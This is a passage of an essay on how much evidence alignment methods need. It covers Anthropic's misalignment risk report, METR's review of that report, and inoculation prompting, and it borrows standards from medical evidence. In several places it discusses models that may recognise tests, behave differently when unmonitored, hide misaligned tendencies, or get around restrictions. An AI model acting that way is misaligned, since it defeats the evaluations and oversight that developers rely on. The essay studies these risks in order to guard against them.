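AI companies have begun to publish arguments like this about real models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its section on misalignment, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is very unlikely.

Anthropic thinks it hasn't missed such misalignment because of its experience with earlier models and with adversarially designed training, the particular training these models received, and its assessment of their alignment. It makes only modest claims for some of these reasons. The training is where an explanation of the company's alignment methods would matter most, but Anthropic concludes from it only that hidden misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

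Several modest reasons can add up to a strong one if they are independent. But experience with earlier models and an assessment of current ones both depend heavily on how models behave in tests. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, both reasons could be weaker.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, though only as a best guess. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would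 detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. But their reason for agreeing matters, because a model that can't cause a catastrophe is safe in that respect whether or not its alignment training worked. Its safety record is therefore little evidence that the training worked. The reason also gets weaker as models become more capable, and developers would then have to rely on the methods whose workings they understand least.

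### A requirement in three steps

None of these authors proposes the following requirement, which is a construction from their work. It asks for different evidence at three points:

1. **Before a laboratory test**, researchers describe a causal path from the method to the model's behaviour, state a hypothesis, and say what result would count against it.
2. **Before claiming an effect**, they run controls for the main rival explanations.
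3. **Before relying on the method in untested conditions**, they provide evidence of mechanism in proportion to how far those conditions are from the ones they tested.

The standard for a laboratory test is deliberately low. The hypothesis doesn't have to persuade a reviewer or include a mechanism. A researcher could propose that fine-tuning on poems about honesty will make a model lie less often than fine-tuning on the same number of poems about the sea. If the two models lie equally often, that counts against the hypothesis. If she has a guess about why the poems would work, she should write it down, because it may affect the design of the test. A proposal fails if nothing connects the method to the behaviour, or if its author would accept any result as a success. Dangerous experiments would still need the usual precautions, and expensive ones would still have to compete for funds.

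One failed test is not necessarily a reason to abandon a method. Kimmelman describes early trials as a search for the right combination of dose, timing, patients and other conditions, which he calls the "intervention ensemble". For an alignment method, the ensemble includes the wording of instructions, the number of examples and the choice of model. A poor result counts against the version tested, and after enough versions have failed, Laplace's rule gives a rough idea of whether to try another.

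The controls researchers need depend on the effect they claim. They will usually need repeated training runs, a second copy of the model fine-tuned on unrelated text and, if they tried many methods, a benchmark they didn't use to choose the best one.

Even a perfect comparison can't show whether training made a model more honest or just better at recognising tests. Researchers need to run a separate test to find out which, or claim only that the model behaves better in the original test.

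Relying on a method in new conditions is where evidence of mechanism matters most. Let *e* be the failure rate in cases like those the developers tested, *u* the share of real cases that are unlike them, and *f* the failure rate in those unfamiliar cases. The overall failure rate is

(1 − *u*)*e* + *uf*

If *e* is 0.1% and *u* is 2%, the overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.1%, depending on *f*. More testing on familiar cases gives a better estimate of *e* but doesn't help estimate *f*. The developers can reduce *u* by testing some of the unfamiliar cases or by not letting the model handle them. Otherwise they need some reason to think *f* is low, and knowing how the method works could provide one.

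Parkkinen and colleagues describe several ways to extrapolate a result from one population to another, and most have a counterpart in AI. Researchers can show that a method works in many different models and expect it to work in the next. If the new model is a fine-tuned version of one they tested, they can argue from common ancestry, as biologists do when they infer from one mammal to another. Or they can compare the important steps of the mechanism in the tested model and the new one.

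The first two kinds of argument may be enough for a modest update to a familiar model. They are weaker for a much more capable model trained from scratch, particularly if it might behave differently when there are no signs of monitoring. For such a model, developers should have evidence from interventions inside it that the method still works the same way and that nothing in the model counteracts it. The possible harm matters too, since a 2% share of unfamiliar cases is more worrying for an agent that controls a company's servers than for a chatbot that recommends recipes.

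Developers who lack this evidence could instead limit the harm if the alignment method fails. In a hypothetical example from Buhl and colleagues, developers keep the agent offline and continue to train it while it works, which keeps the conditions of use close to those of training. With these measures, they don't need to understand the method as thoroughly.

### Applying the steps to inoculation prompting

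Inoculation prompting easily meets the standard for a laboratory test. It has a causal path, because it changes the model's weights. The hypothesis is that the model will show the unwanted trait less often once the instruction is removed. If an irrelevant instruction worked just as well, that would count against the hypothesis. Even the early theory about obedience would have been an acceptable guess.

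The evidence for later claims is more mixed. The table applies Parkkinen and colleagues' grades to four of them. Other people could reasonably choose slightly different grades.

| Claim about inoculation prompting | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It makes the unwanted trait rarer in ordinary use, in the kinds of model tested | Provisionally established | Several groups found this, but irrelevant instructions sometimes have part of the same effect |
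| It works mainly by making the trait less surprising during training | Arguable | The experiments with Alice and Bob support this, but the owl results don't fit |
| It removes the trait | Ruled out | Several groups brought the trait back with suitable prompts |
| It will keep the trait rare in a new, more capable model that meets unfamiliar prompts | Speculative | Nobody has shown what brings the trait back in such a model |

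To strengthen the claim about ordinary use, researchers should repeat each training run several times and compare the real instruction with a range of irrelevant ones. Riché and Warncke used a range of instructions but only one run for each result. The experiment would take fairly little compute on small models and would show how much of the benefit comes from asking for the trait.

The last claim needs a different kind of evidence. Researchers have found that the trait tends to return when a prompt puts the model into an internal state like its state during training. If this similarity causes the return, developers could find dangerous prompts by looking for that state, much as doctors now look for the gene variant before prescribing abacavir. So far the evidence is only correlational. To test whether the similarity is the cause, researchers could push the model towards that state without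 changing the prompt and see whether the trait returns. They could also push the model away from that state when a dangerous prompt arrives and see whether the trait stays away. They would then have to repeat the experiment in the model the company wants to release.

Until then, a company could reasonably use inoculation prompting as one of several measures, but it would not have good grounds to tell the public that a model trained on cheating no longer has any tendency to cheat.

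### Would people just invent a story?

Researchers can easily make up a mechanism, as the proposal for contemplative AI shows. This does little harm at the laboratory stage, because all they gain is permission to run an inexpensive test, which they could have had without a mechanism.

The danger is greater when a company has money at stake in releasing a model. Andreoletti and Teira, two critics of the medical scheme, distinguish rules from standards. "Approve the drug after two positive trials" is a rule that leaves little room for argument. Under a standard such as "evidence in proportion to the distance", a company will be tempted to argue that its new model is very close to the old one. Greenhalgh adds that medicine has no agreed way to choose between mechanisms that sound equally plausible, so requiring one may lend authority to "whichever account is nearest to hand".

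Jones and colleagues reply that a careful procedure can control this kind of judgement. Their example is the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), which classifies substances and other exposures by how strong the evidence is that they cause cancer. IARC searches the literature and invites anyone to submit studies. Separate groups of experts then assess the human studies, the animal studies and the evidence of mechanism. Each group must choose from a few fixed verdicts, such as "strong", "limited" or "inadequate" for mechanism. All the groups then meet to agree on a classification. IARC also has strict rules about conflicts of interest.

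AI companies could adopt much of this. Before seeing a company's results, outside experts could decide which conditions count as untested, and different people could judge the evidence of mechanism and the benchmark scores. Current practice falls short of this. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it, though it made no redactions and METR didn't change its conclusions. METR expects different terms in future.

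A good procedure can't make weak evidence strong. But alignment researchers have an advantage over doctors here. When two explanations sound equally plausible, researchers can often train a model for which the explanations predict different behaviour.

### What if nobody can get the evidence?

Buhl and colleagues couldn't fill in all the boxes for an imaginary agent, and interpretability researchers can explain only part of what a real model does. If companies are required to provide evidence that nobody can produce, they may ignore the requirement or offer something that only looks like evidence.

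For many uses, developers can instead restrict what the model is allowed to do, watch it closely, or keep humans in charge of important decisions. Each of these measures reduces the evidence they need, because the requirement applies only to reliance on the alignment method.

These options become less helpful as models improve. A very capable agent may be able to get around restrictions, and having people check everything it does makes it less useful. At that point, developers might lack both a good argument that the model can't do serious harm and good evidence that it won't. Under the requirement, they couldn't rely on their alignment methods, and a competitor might release a similar model anyway. This is a real drawback, but without the requirement, developers would know just as little and be less likely to admit it.

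### The cost of waiting

Delaying a method that works can hurt people. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a day, and a new method would cut the number of seriously harmful ones from 10 per million to 4 per million. If the company waits 90 days for an explanation of how the method works, users will receive 54,000 seriously harmful answers that the method would have prevented.

But the company can add the method to its existing safeguards before it has evidence of mechanism, as long as it has good evidence of an effect and has checked for side effects. Doctors likewise prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. The company needs evidence of mechanism only when it wants to do something riskier because of the method, such as removing a filter or giving the model access to customers' bank accounts.

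Flecainide and the defences against prompt injection showed that the check for side effects shouldn't be a formality. Developers would find many side effects through broad tests, even without knowing the mechanism.

Asking for evidence of mechanism can save time. Parkkinen and colleagues point out that regulators who consider it can sometimes approve a drug or restrict a dangerous chemical without waiting for as many clinical studies. Kimmelman and London don't see how medicine advances by "forging ahead on the basis of predictions of dubious reliability".

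### Are large behavioural tests enough?

Some developers would rather spend the money on more tests. If a model has no failures in *n* independent tests, we can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/*n*. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a chatbot that gives 100 million answers a day could still fail up to 10,000 times a day, but the developer can run more tests or sample real conversations after a limited release.

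This is often a better use of money than trying to explain the model. Parkkinen and colleagues accept that enough good trials can establish a causal claim without any details of the mechanism, and the same should be true of an alignment method that developers use in the conditions they tested. Real conversations are particularly useful because they rule out the possibility that the model behaves well only because it recognises a test.

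The calculation assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Attackers don't choose their prompts at random, and next year's users will ask for things that nobody asks for today. Developers can cope with this when failures are visible and not too serious. For example, they can retrain a chatbot that starts to flatter people or refuse pharmacists' questions. Sampling conversations is much less useful against a rare action that does great harm the first time, because developers would learn about it only after the harm was done.
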